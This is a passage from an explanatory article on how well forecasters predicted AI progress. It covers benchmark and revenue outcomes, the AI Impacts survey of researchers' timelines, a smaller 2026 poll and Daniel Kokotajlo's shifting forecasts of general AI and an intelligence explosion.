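| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
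| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the company heads' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

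These misses are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. Todd also explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasters did better in another check, which covered only 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60 percent and AI scored 72.6. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Forecasters could evidently predict a year ahead in most fields, but they underestimated progress when they had to guess how long the faster trend would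 continue.

A Stanford expert panel that reviews AI every five years reached the same view as Todd over a longer period. It found that few people had predicted where AI would be today, "even five years ago" (quoted in Smith 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

### What experts expect now

Forecasts in the largest survey of AI researchers have been moving closer to Kurzweil's. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organizers wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and used 1,580 replies. They asked by what year there would be a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

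The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. It moved 19 years earlier in eight years and is now 13 years later than Kurzweil's unchanged prediction of 2029.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the organizers asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than when they asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The gap between the two answers is bigger than the one between most forecasters and their critics.

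The sample also has weaknesses. People who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it, but staff at the leading companies publish less than they used to and are probably under-represented. The answers are also two years old. On average, the people who chose 2042 expected AI to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis in about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Their other dates may well have changed since.

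A smaller and more recent survey points that way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent thought such AI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent within three to five. On this definition, the first group might count Kurzweil's 2029 forecast as already met. But just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expected general AI within five years apparently doubted that present methods were enough.

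Individual forecasters have moved even further. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* traces the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project. His answers implied a median of about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. His median was 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. This shift of forty years in under five may reflect fast learning, but it also shows that little evidence supported the first date.

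In November 2026 Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". His is the next predicted date to arrive, two years before Kurzweil's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine adds that even most people who fear such an outcome expect it to be a few years away. The most influential new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic.
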